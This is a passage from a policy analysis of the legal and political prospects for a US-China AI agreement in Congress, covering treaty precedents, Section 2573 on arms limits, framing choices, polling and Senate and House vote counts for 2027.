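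Signing the convention did not make the United States a member. Joe Biden left office without sending it to the Senate, and Trump does not appear to have sent it either. In September 2025 one of Trump's officials told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to exercise central control over AI. The convention would also be a poor substitute for the sample agreement, because it does not cover training runs or chips and China has not signed it.

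The US position on the newer UN cybercrime convention is similar. The Biden administration let the General Assembly adopt it by consensus in December 2024. More than 70 countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not, and the State Department said it was still reviewing the text. Technology companies and human rights groups oppose the convention because it lets governments seek electronic evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and in some countries those crimes include criticizing the government.

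### Why some succeeded and others failed

One possible explanation is timing, because rules are easier to accept before there is an industry to object. This fits the Outer Space Treaty, which put private companies under government supervision when hardly any worked in space. It also fits a 1991 addition to the Antarctic Treaty that banned mining for at least 50 years. Congress had called for the ban, and the Senate approved the addition within about a year.

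Whether an industry already existed explains less about a treaty's fate than whether organized groups at home expected to gain or lose from it. The Moon Agreement failed even though nobody was mining the moon in 1979. Radio and recorded music were already large industries when the Senate approved treaties on them without opposition. Broadcasters needed common frequencies to avoid interference, and record companies wanted foreign governments to stop piracy.

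Military support matters when a treaty affects weapons. Kennedy would have had great difficulty getting the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty through the Senate without the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs also supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned underground tests too, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Military support was not a factor in the copyright treaties.

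It is harder to judge how much the earlier approvals depended on a less divided Senate. All the unanimous roll calls in the table date from 1961 to 1979. But the Senate approved the copyright treaties under a president of the other party, and as recently as 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment, on refrigerants that warm the climate, by 69 to 27. Still, 27 votes is a lot of opposition to a treaty that American manufacturers had asked for. A divided Senate is much less likely to approve a treaty that companies dislike.

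The table is also a biased sample, because presidents seldom ask for a vote they expect to lose. *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf 2015) cites one analyst's count that the Senate had voted down 22 treaties in US history and blocked 108 by not voting. The Senate rejected only one of about 20 arms control agreements that the United States signed over 60 years, but it did not vote on three others that it would probably have rejected at the time. It consented to one of those three, a 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests, 16 years later, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on better ways to check compliance.

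Negotiators add to the bias by writing texts that senators can accept, as they did when they left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty's ban. The table is therefore weak evidence of how an AI treaty would fare if a president sent it to the Senate without first securing the votes.

Domestic cost is the explanation that best fits AI. It is too late to write the rules before the AI industry exists, and its companies are among the richest in the world. Clauses 1 and 2, on notices of incidents and large training runs, resemble the space registration convention, which requires information but does not restrict what companies do. A treaty limited to those two clauses could plausibly win broad support.

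Clause 6, the cap on training, has no parallel in the table because none of the ten treaties required a large, lawful American industry to give up something profitable. The Montreal Protocol and its Kigali Amendment required this for certain chemicals, but the manufacturers had substitutes to sell. A company that gave up its largest training runs would have no obvious substitute, so it would probably support a cap only if it expected its rivals to lose at least as much.

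## Presenting the agreement as arms control, trade or technology cooperation

A president can describe the sample agreement as arms control, a trade deal or technology cooperation. The description will affect how senators and voters react, and it can also have legal effects. For example, a 1961 law restricts how the United States may accept limits on its armaments, but joint research faces no such restriction.

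A new title alone won't change how Congress handles the agreement. Each house has a nonpartisan parliamentarian who advises on which committees should get a bill, based on what the bill would do. A bill that changes tariffs goes to the committees that write tax law, even if its sponsors call it arms control. If negotiators want Congress to handle the agreement under a given label, they therefore have to write terms that match it. Export controls would go to their usual committees in any case.

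| | Arms control | Trade | Technology cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Senate committees | Foreign Relations; Armed Services | Finance | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Main House committees | Foreign Affairs; Armed Services | Ways and Means | Science, Space and Technology |
| Main statutes | Arms Control and Disarmament Act | Tariff laws of 1962 and 1974 | Laws on science agreements and AI research |
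| Usual route | Treaty, or approval by both houses | Approval by both houses, or a deal under existing tariff laws | Executive agreement or nonbinding memorandum |
| Likely allies | Senators who want inspections or a pause | Chipmakers and other exporters | Universities and standards experts |
| Likely opponents | Defense hawks who expect China to cheat | Members who oppose selling China advanced chips | Members who oppose sharing research with China |
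| What Beijing might infer | Washington sees AI as a weapon and will want inspections | American restrictions have a price | Washington is willing to share technology |

### The law on limiting armaments

Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the government from using any statute to accept an obligation that limits the country's armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it does so by treaty or Congress authorizes it by passing a further law. The rule comes from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 and covered limits of any size until Congress added the quoted phrase in 1994.

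The rule would block a statute-anchored executive agreement that significantly limited American weapons, but not a nonbinding commitment. In 1991, for example, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts, without any binding agreement. The rule also doesn't cover promises to share information. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and Ronald Reagan did not have to send that agreement to the Senate. The 1988 agreement is a good precedent for clause 2, which covers notice of large training runs.

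Section 2573 matters most where the president could otherwise act alone. A cap on companies' training runs already requires a new law, which could also satisfy Section 2573. But the president commands the armed forces, so he could order the Pentagon to keep its own models below the cap. Section 2573 would prevent him from turning that order into a binding promise to China without approval from Congress or the Senate.

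The president's lawyers might reply that the rule covers only actions under a statute, and that he can make the promise on his constitutional powers alone. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), an opinion for Richard Nixon's counsel, found that Congress had passed the rule to stop presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own, which makes that argument harder to make.

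While Congress considered Nixon's two arms agreements with Moscow, he and the Soviet government had agreed not to do anything that either one would prohibit. In the same opinion, the department's lawyers admitted that this was arguably an unauthorized limit on American arms. They accepted it because Nixon was seeking Congress's approval, and because countries are generally expected not to undermine agreements they have signed. They added that the government could stop work on the affected projects by canceling its contracts. A president could similarly hold the Pentagon's training runs below an agreed cap while Congress considered an AI agreement, though this would not restrict anyone else's.

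A president might also claim that section 2573 is unconstitutional. A 1994 law required changes to the missile defense treaty to go through the Senate as treaties, according to the Heritage Foundation. When a 1996 bill contained a similar requirement for adding countries to that treaty, the Justice Department's *Memorandum for the Counsel to the President* (1996) argued that the bill intruded on the president's exclusive powers to interpret treaties and recognize foreign states. That objection would be weaker against section 2573, because a new AI agreement with China would hardly involve those powers and the section also lets the president seek approval from both houses instead of the Senate alone.

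### Is a frontier model an armament?

The 1961 act doesn't define "armaments", but the U.S. Code defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds". A lawyer could argue that Congress chose broad words to cover weapons not yet invented. Some AI models can already do militarily useful work. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts that an unreleased Anthropic model found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A military could use flaws like these to attack an enemy's networks.

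Dodge and Hochberg nevertheless call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief, plan an email scam and help design a protein on the same day. Section 2576 of the act supports their view because it lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. Section 2573 also refers to the armaments "of the United States", a phrase that fits the government's own weapons better than a company's product.

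The stronger argument is that commercial models are not armaments. If usefulness to an army were enough to make something an armament, a limit on trucks might need a treaty. A model that the Pentagon trained to guide drones is different, because it would be part of a weapon. A data center is even harder to call an armament than a commercial model, because it holds general-purpose computers. But section 2573 also covers limits on the armed forces, and an agreement that closed the military's own data centers could impose such a limit.

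Clause 6, which caps training, should therefore state whether it covers military models. Exempting them would avoid section 2573, but each government would then have to trust that the other's military was not training larger models in secret.

### The nuclear comparison

Some supporters of an agreement present it as arms control. In a September post, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) likened the AI treaty he wants from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

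The treaty in this comparison, Reagan's 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, was a political success, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. It also let Soviet inspectors monitor, for up to 13 years, what left a rocket-motor plant in Utah run by the contractor Hercules. This is a closer precedent for clause 5, on foreign inspectors, than visits to government bases in Antarctica. But the plant made missile motors for the government, while a large data center may serve thousands of private customers.

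*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to describe AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. Some do compare advanced chips with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, since governments can try to control the supply of both. That comparison supports clause 4, on chip exports, more than it supports a training cap.

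The arms control label would change who runs the talks. By law, the secretary of state has primary responsibility for arms control negotiations, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China in 2026. The label would also give Congress more information about whether China was keeping its promises. A yearly report required by law covers other countries' compliance with arms control "agreements or commitments", which could include a nonbinding text. Under another law, if the president refers a suspected serious breach of an arms control treaty for review, the Senate Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Intelligence committees get the results within 60 days.

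China might suspect that the arms control label was meant to draw it into talks on nuclear weapons, which it has long resisted because its arsenal is smaller. Trump raised the idea of three-way arms control talks with China and Russia when he met Xi in September, according to *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited the White House. Individual words can also raise objections. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged.

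### The agreement as a trade deal

Trade law gives the president some express powers to negotiate. Under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can make binding agreements in which a foreign country promises to end an unfair trade practice. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president negotiate limits on imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026 concerned a different law and left both powers in place. These powers could support promises about tariffs and imports, but not a requirement that American companies test their models. A broader agreement would need approval from Congress, and trade promotion authority, which once guaranteed a vote, has expired.

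Chips give the president more bargaining power than AI services do. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, with exemptions for chips bound for American data centers. He could offer to lower the tariff on chips headed for China if the buyers reported where they were using them. Threatening to keep American AI services out of China would achieve little, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

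Digital trade chapters in recent trade agreements could also hinder testing. The agreement with Mexico and Canada bars each government from requiring a foreign company to hand over source code before it can sell software, though a regulator may still ask for the code in a specific investigation. Clause 3 requires tests of every frontier model before release, so a trade version of the AI agreement would need an explicit exception for routine safety tests. In 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting similar rules at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

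Presenting the agreement as trade would make it easier for unrelated disputes to disrupt it. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain over trade disagreements. China could expect the same treatment, and might also conclude that it could buy its way out of chip restrictions. American critics could object that China bought less than 60 percent of the exports it had promised to buy under its 2020 trade deal with Trump.

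### The agreement as technology cooperation

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, soon after the United States and China established diplomatic relations. It set general terms under which their government agencies could arrange joint research. The two governments renewed it about every five years, and it never needed a vote in Congress.

By 2023, a group of House Republicans led by Mike Gallagher wanted the State Department to let the US-China science and technology agreement lapse, because they feared that joint research was helping China's military. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, let it expire in August 2024 and signed a five-year renewal that December. The renewed agreement is limited to basic research and excludes AI and other critical technologies. The two governments would therefore have to amend it or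 sign a new agreement to cover joint work on AI testing.

The Trump administration has made several technology deals with allies. In September and October 2025 it signed nonbinding "technology prosperity" memoranda with Britain, Japan and South Korea. The British and Japanese ones include joint work by government AI testing institutes. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI, which India joined in February 2026. These deals are partly meant to make the United States and its allies less dependent on China. Beijing would probably see an offer of only joint testing as much less than Washington gives its partners, and would probably ask for looser chip controls as well.

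Some senators already favor the language of standards and testing. In September 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on AI guardrails. Their letter, quoted in the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, also asked for technical means of verifying the agreement, like those in an arms control agreement. The word "cooperation" could be less popular with voters because, according to the conservative think tank American Compass, most Americans are skeptical of sharing technology with China.

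### How wording affects public support

Nobody appears to have tested these three labels on an AI agreement with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest experiment, a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that an AI arms race was beginning, and some also read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

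The Musk article reduced support for more military AI spending by 27 percent, but the other articles had little effect. None of them clearly increased support for cooperating with China. Two articles warned of war and only one changed people's views, so the experiment is weak evidence that the warning itself works.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random. Across the seven countries, people were about three percentage points more likely to choose a proposal with international rules than one with national rules. This preference was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace, which slightly supports presenting the agreement as arms control. But Americans as a group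 showed no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Polls suggest that each label would appeal to different voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI, while Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor international coordination. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions, but the questions described different policies, so the wording alone can't explain the range.

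A proposal to ban a weapon can win support from both parties. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, after reading arguments on both sides, 74 percent of 1,202 adults favored working toward a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two points. This is encouraging for an agreement on military AI, but the support may not extend to an agreement covering chatbots, which are much harder to picture as weapons.

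Talking about rivalry with China can increase public support for developing AI quickly. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. A president who justified chip controls by warning about China might therefore lose some support for limits on AI at home.

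Trump often presents AI as a race. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This approach probably appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats, since 54 percent of Republicans consider it important for the United States to lead in AI, against 34 percent of Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The term "super intelligence" could also cause a legal problem. Trump uses it for AI in general, but a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities or could destroy humanity. A clause that limited "super intelligence" without defining it could be read as covering all chatbots or only systems that do not exist. Negotiators should define the limit by something measurable, such as the number of operations in a training run.

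### Two clauses under each label

The table gives possible wording for clause 2, on notice of large training runs, and clause 4, on chip exports.

| Label | Clause 2 | Clause 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Each party shall give 14 days' notice of any training run above the agreed size, civilian or military, and shall not interfere with the other's monitoring. | Neither party shall transfer listed chips to countries outside the agreement. Each shall declare its transfers every year. |
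| Trade | A company that sells AI services in the other party's market shall notify that party's regulator before a training run above the agreed size. | The United States shall license an agreed number of listed chips at an agreed tariff. China shall report who holds each chip and where. |
| Technology cooperation | The two governments' testing institutes intend to exchange summaries of large training runs that developers volunteer. | The participants intend to develop a common method of checking a chip's location. |

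The arms control version of clause 2 is the most useful, because it includes military training runs. Notices alone don't limit armaments, so section 2573 would not require a vote. The promise not to interfere with monitoring is common in arms control agreements, and Scher and colleagues use it in their draft. The trade version would cover almost nobody, since the leading American developers don't sell their services in China. The cooperation version could start soonest, but it would be voluntary, so developers with something to hide could stay out.

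For clause 4, the trade version gives China a reason to report where its chips are, because it would get more chips in return. Members of Congress who want to keep advanced chips out of China would oppose that exchange. The arms control version would make China a partner in keeping chips from other countries, which would make it awkward for Washington to keep denying them to China. The cooperation version leaves American export controls as they are, but it wouldn't require either government to track chips.

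A president could use different labels for a tariff cut and for rules on military training runs, preferably in separate agreements. If one bill contained both, the House would probably send it to the Ways and Means, Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees, and a delay in any of them could hold up both provisions.

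## Counting votes in the Congress that sits from January 2027

Neither party can get an AI agreement through the Senate alone, either as a treaty or as a bill. From January 2027, 56 senators will sit with the Democrats and 44 with the Republicans. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 11 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. A bill needs 60 votes for cloture, so four Republicans would be enough. The bill must also pass the House and get the president's signature.

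The Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November and will have their largest advantage there in 16 years, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). In the House, they had won 260 seats by December 4, with two races undecided, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). That leaves at least 173 Republicans. A bill needs 218 votes if every member takes part, so it could pass the House without Republican votes even if 42 Democrats voted against it.

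### Absences and defections

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it needs two fewer votes for every three senators who stay away. A Republican who wanted neither to vote for an AI treaty nor to be blamed for defeating it could help it pass by missing the vote. If 16 Republicans stayed away, the 56 Democrats could approve a treaty alone.

Cloture, by contrast, requires three-fifths of all senators in office, whether or not they attend. An absent Republican therefore has the same effect as one who votes no, and supporters must replace every absent Democrat with another Republican. If opponents filibustered a treaty, its supporters would need 60 votes to end the debate.

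The table shows how many Republican votes each step would require. The House rows assume 260 Democrats and 435 members.

| Step | Votes needed if all attend | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree | If three Republicans are absent | If three Democrats are absent | If ten Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Cloture on a bill | 60 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
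| House passage of a bill | 218 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate vote to override a veto | 67 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| House vote to override a veto | 290 | 30 | 28 | 31 | 40 |

Ten Democrats could plausibly defect. The party gained nine seats, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, and some of the winners will want to show their independence from the party's leaders. Mary Peltola of Alaska, for example, campaigned as an independent-minded moderate (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Other Democrats might reject an agreement because Donald Trump had negotiated it, or because it sent more chips to China.

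Democrats could lower the 60-vote threshold themselves, since a simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules. That became less likely when Chuck Schumer kept his position as the party's Senate leader, defeating Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to change the filibuster (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Congress can already pass some budget measures by a simple majority. These could pay for testing staff or inspectors, but the rules for them exclude provisions that are mainly regulation, such as a cap on training runs. Changing the filibuster would not affect the two-thirds vote for treaties, which the Constitution requires.

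### The new committee chairs

Committee chairs can hold up a treaty or bill before it reaches a floor vote. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains that the majority party usually picks its most senior member on each committee as chair, so most of the names are already clear. Four of the names in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Elizabeth Warren and Maria Cantwell are now the senior Democrats on their committees.

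| Committee | Expected chair | Record on AI and China |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Foreign Relations | Chris Coons | Sponsored a 2025 resolution against selling China advanced AI chips |
| Senate Armed Services | Jack Reed | Opposed Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China in 2025 |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Asked Trump for an AI agreement with China; wants tighter chip controls |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | Asked Trump for an AI agreement with China |
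| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | Led a House letter asking for AI talks with China |
| House Armed Services | Adam Smith | Did not sign the House letter |

Coons, who matters most for a treaty, replaces the retiring Jeanne Shaheen as the leading Democrat on Foreign Relations. Shaheen was a prominent supporter of the last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Coons has concentrated on keeping America ahead of China. His 2025 resolution, which the Republican Tom Cotton cosponsored, stressed American "primacy in artificial intelligence", according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). He could still support an agreement, but he would probably scrutinize anything that limited American developers more than Chinese ones.

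### Three separate questions

Members of Congress disagree about whether to regulate AI at home, whether to restrict China's access to American technology, and whether to bind the United States through an international agreement. A member's position on one of these questions is a poor predictor of their position on the other two.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants the federal government to test advanced AI models. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut most American ties with China in AI, including joint research. He could easily vote for the domestic law on pre-release testing needed to carry out clause 3 of the sample agreement, but against an agreement with China that contained the same clause.

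Van Hollen has asked Trump for a formal AI agreement with China, stronger safeguards at home and the return of suspended export controls. Semafor wrote that the debate over AI talks with China, after Trump's visit there in May, did not divide neatly by party. Some people saw value in talks but still distrusted China, while others thought talks could backfire.

### Who has asked for an agreement with China

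The clearest support for an agreement comes from the 17 Democratic senators, led by Van Hollen, who wrote to Trump in September. Their letter asked him to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The senators also wanted domestic safeguards to go ahead without waiting for China. They noted that American testing was voluntary, while China reportedly required tests and registration for some AI applications, though they were unsure how consistently it applied those rules.

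The 17 were just over a third of the Senate's Democrats at the time. Signing a letter is also easier than voting for a treaty, and asking a president to "consider" a pause is weaker than promising to support one. But Warren and Ben Ray Luján, who both signed, will be in the party's leadership from January, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

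House Democrats asked for less. On September 18, Meeks and 28 colleagues wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury to request regular talks with China. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

- shared safety standards and "red lines"
- a permanent crisis channel
- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
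- contact between American and Chinese researchers

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an incident channel a week later. The letter's signers did not ask for a binding agreement, inspections or a cap. One of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents the District of Columbia and cannot vote on the House floor. Another, James McGovern, is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of most House debates.

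No Republican signed either letter. Some may have chosen not to sign because Democrats organized both, so this is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on an agreement that Trump himself had made.

The most far-reaching proposal is the bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The ban would extend to systems with warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions.

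The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements on a ban. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. They have a point, because a pause in the United States alone would let Chinese developers catch up. Sanders and Casar could answer the objection by making the pause conditional on China accepting one, but it would then depend on a negotiation that might never succeed.

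### Bills to regulate AI at home

More Republicans have supported domestic rules than an international agreement. The main bills would create some of the powers the sample agreement requires, though most of these bills do not mention China.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal program to test and monitor advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a Senate vote in September 2026 |
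| Frontier Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and others | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Introduced in July 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a way for people to shut an AI system down | Lieu was seeking support in September 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Announced in September 2026 |

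None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. They expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The chip bills planned for the annual defense bill have a better chance of passing before then.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the most useful for clause 3. It would put the testing program in the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they had taken part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote after AI agents had hacked into public websites. They argued that industry-led testing was not enough.

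The Frontier Act is milder. It would set stricter requirements for larger developers than for smaller ones, and its incident reports would support clause 1 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Their first draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Many Republicans want national rules to replace state ones, while many Democrats want to keep state laws until the national rules are strong. That dispute could defeat a bill even if most senators accepted its testing provisions.

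Senators were also discussing a broader "duty of care" in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In August, Coons and four other Democrats questioned the administration's voluntary system for reviewing models before release, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). They complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque.

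So far, very little of this activity has led to votes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, indicated that the House would not act on AI before the election and warned against smothering American innovation. From January a Democratic speaker, probably Hakeem Jeffries, will decide which bills get a vote.

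### Republicans who prefer light regulation

Trump remains the main obstacle to domestic rules. In September he wrote on social media that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while he opposed regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, has proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Some Republicans would also reject foreign inspectors as a loss of sovereignty, even if they accepted testing by American officials.

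Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Congress should pass light rules aimed at the main concerns, because any AI bill must survive Trump's veto. This reasoning holds for domestic bills that Trump dislikes, since an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. It doesn't apply to an agreement that Trump has negotiated, because he would want Congress to pass the bill implementing it.

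Republican senators are less united behind light regulation than Trump's statements suggest. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That margin exaggerates Republican support for regulation, because Cruz and others voted to remove the ban only once it was clear they would lose. But several Republicans had opposed the ban before then. A president who wanted four Republican votes for a testing bill could start with them.

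### China hawks in both parties

Chip controls have the broadest support in Congress. A House committee approved chip tracking with no votes against, and Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, introduced the bill on chipmaking equipment. In September Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race".

Schumer, Reed, Coons and Warren signed an August 2025 letter against letting Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China in return for a fee, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025). Schumer, Warren, Van Hollen and Luján signed a letter, published by Sen. Ron Wyden's office, calling for suspended export controls to be restored. Warren, Van Hollen and Luján also asked Trump for an AI agreement with China.

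Democrats who want both an agreement and chip controls are consistent as long as the agreement keeps the controls in place. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles without selling each other missile parts. But China has little reason to accept strict limits on its AI developers if it gets no relief from chip controls. A president who offered that relief might persuade China to sign but lose the support of some Democrats who had asked for the agreement.

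### What voters in each party say

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats are closer together on AI than their representatives are. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans preferred keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

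These answers suggest that a Republican senator could support testing without upsetting most Republican voters. They are weaker evidence of how those voters would view an agreement, because Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not China. The same voters might answer differently if they thought American rules would help a Chinese company take the lead.

None of these polls asked about a binding agreement with China that would limit American companies. The Program for Public Consultation came closest to asking about an AI treaty with its question on lethal autonomous weapons, on which Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. Its survey presented the arguments more evenly than voters would hear them in an election campaign, especially if companies spent heavily on advertising.

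Senators also care about how strongly voters feel. Many people who tell a pollster they support AI rules will never choose a candidate on that basis. A Republican senator could lose a primary over a vote that slightly pleased most voters but angered a small group with high turnout.

### The Republican votes for New START

The 2010 vote on New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a useful comparison because the party numbers were similar. The Democrats had 58 senators then, two more than they will have in January. The Senate approved the treaty on December 22 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the 65 it needed with three senators absent. All 58 Democrats and 13 of the 42 Republicans voted yes.

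An AI treaty would need a smaller share of the Republicans than New START did, 11 out of 44. But New START had several advantages. It replaced a treaty that had expired a year before, ending its inspections, so Republicans could vote to restore a system they knew. Military leaders supported New START, as did former secretaries of state from Republican administrations. Barack Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the factories and laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

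An AI treaty would have no earlier agreement to restore. A president could copy Obama's bargain by promising money for AI research, secure data centers or cyber defense. This might attract Republicans who worry about falling behind China, but it would not help companies that had to give up a profitable model.

Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, worked hard for New START. The committee's current chair, Republican Jim Risch, voted against it. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for it, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be in the new Senate.

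New START may also make Republican votes look harder to win than they would be under Trump, because in 2010 Republicans were voting on a Democratic president's treaty. When Republican presidents sent arms agreements to Democratic Senates, few senators opposed them. Two voted against Richard Nixon's 1972 agreement, five against Ronald Reagan's 1987 treaty, and six against the 1991 treaty that George H. W. Bush signed with the Soviet Union. But senators of both parties were more willing to cooperate in those years, and the agreements limited weapons that the government owned. Still, an agreement that Trump sent to the Senate and campaigned for would have a much better chance than one from a Democratic president.

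### The president's power to withhold an agreement

These vote counts matter only if the president wants an agreement. Congress can pass a domestic AI law over his veto, but it can't negotiate with Beijing or make him sign what his diplomats negotiate. He can also sign a treaty and never send it to the Senate. Bill Clinton did this with the Kyoto climate agreement, after the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining an agreement on terms like Kyoto's.

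A president can delay or abandon a treaty even after sending it to the Senate. In January 1980, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering his arms treaty because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. In 1912, William Howard Taft refused to ratify two arbitration treaties with Britain and France after senators changed them. A president can also decline to send the final notice that brings a congressional-executive agreement into force.

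Congress therefore cannot bring about an agreement with China before January 2029 unless Trump wants one. Alone, it could at most pass a law granting the domestic powers, over his veto if necessary, for the next president to use. If Hawley and Blumenthal's bill were in force, for instance, a new president could promise compulsory testing without waiting for another vote.

### How the sample agreement might fare

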